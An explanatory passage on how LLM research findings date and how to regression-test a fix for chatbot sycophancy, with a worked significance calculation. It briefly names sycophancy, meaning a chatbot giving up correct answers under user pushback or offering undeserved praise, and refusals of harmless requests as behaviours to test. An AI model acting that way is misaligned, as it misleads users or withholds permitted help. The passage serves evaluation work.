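Gabashvili stresses that a finding about a model does not become false when a successor is released. The risk is that authors or readers apply it to AI in general. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 journal article reporting that doctoral students outperform "generative AI" on certain exam questions. Its methods section identifies the AI as GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Turner recommends posting results as preprints first. Naming the model and its date next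 to the claim would also help.

### Checking a fix

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The same idea applies to fixes for language models. Suppose developers have trained a chatbot to stand by its correct answers when users object.

1. **Keep the old test.** Save the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rule, along with the old model's answer to every question. Otherwise a change in the score might come from a change in the test.
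2. **Write new variants.** Use different topics, politer and ruder objections, and longer arguments. CheckList's three types of test are a good starting point. Some of the users should be right, because a chatbot that never changes its mind would pass the old test perfectly, much as a model that always answers "prime" passes a test of primes.
3. **Test behaviour that the fix did not target.** This includes general knowledge, output format, refusals of harmless requests, and other forms of sycophancy such as undeserved praise.
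4. **Rerun everything on each release.** Include updates that keep the model's name, and add new variants each time in case the old ones have entered the training data.

The developers should compare the results question by question, because an average can hide new errors. Chen and colleagues saw this with visual puzzles, where GPT-4 improved by two points overall between March and June but failed some puzzles it had solved before. Suppose a fix corrects 30 of 1,000 answers and spoils 20 others. Accuracy rises by one point, and a standard test for paired results gives

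z = (30 − 20) / √(30 + 20) ≈ 1.4

which is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the improvement may be chance. The 20 spoiled answers still need checking. If most involve users who were right, the fix has made the chatbot stubborn. If they have nothing in common, they may be answers that vary from one try to the next, and running each question several times on both versions would show this.
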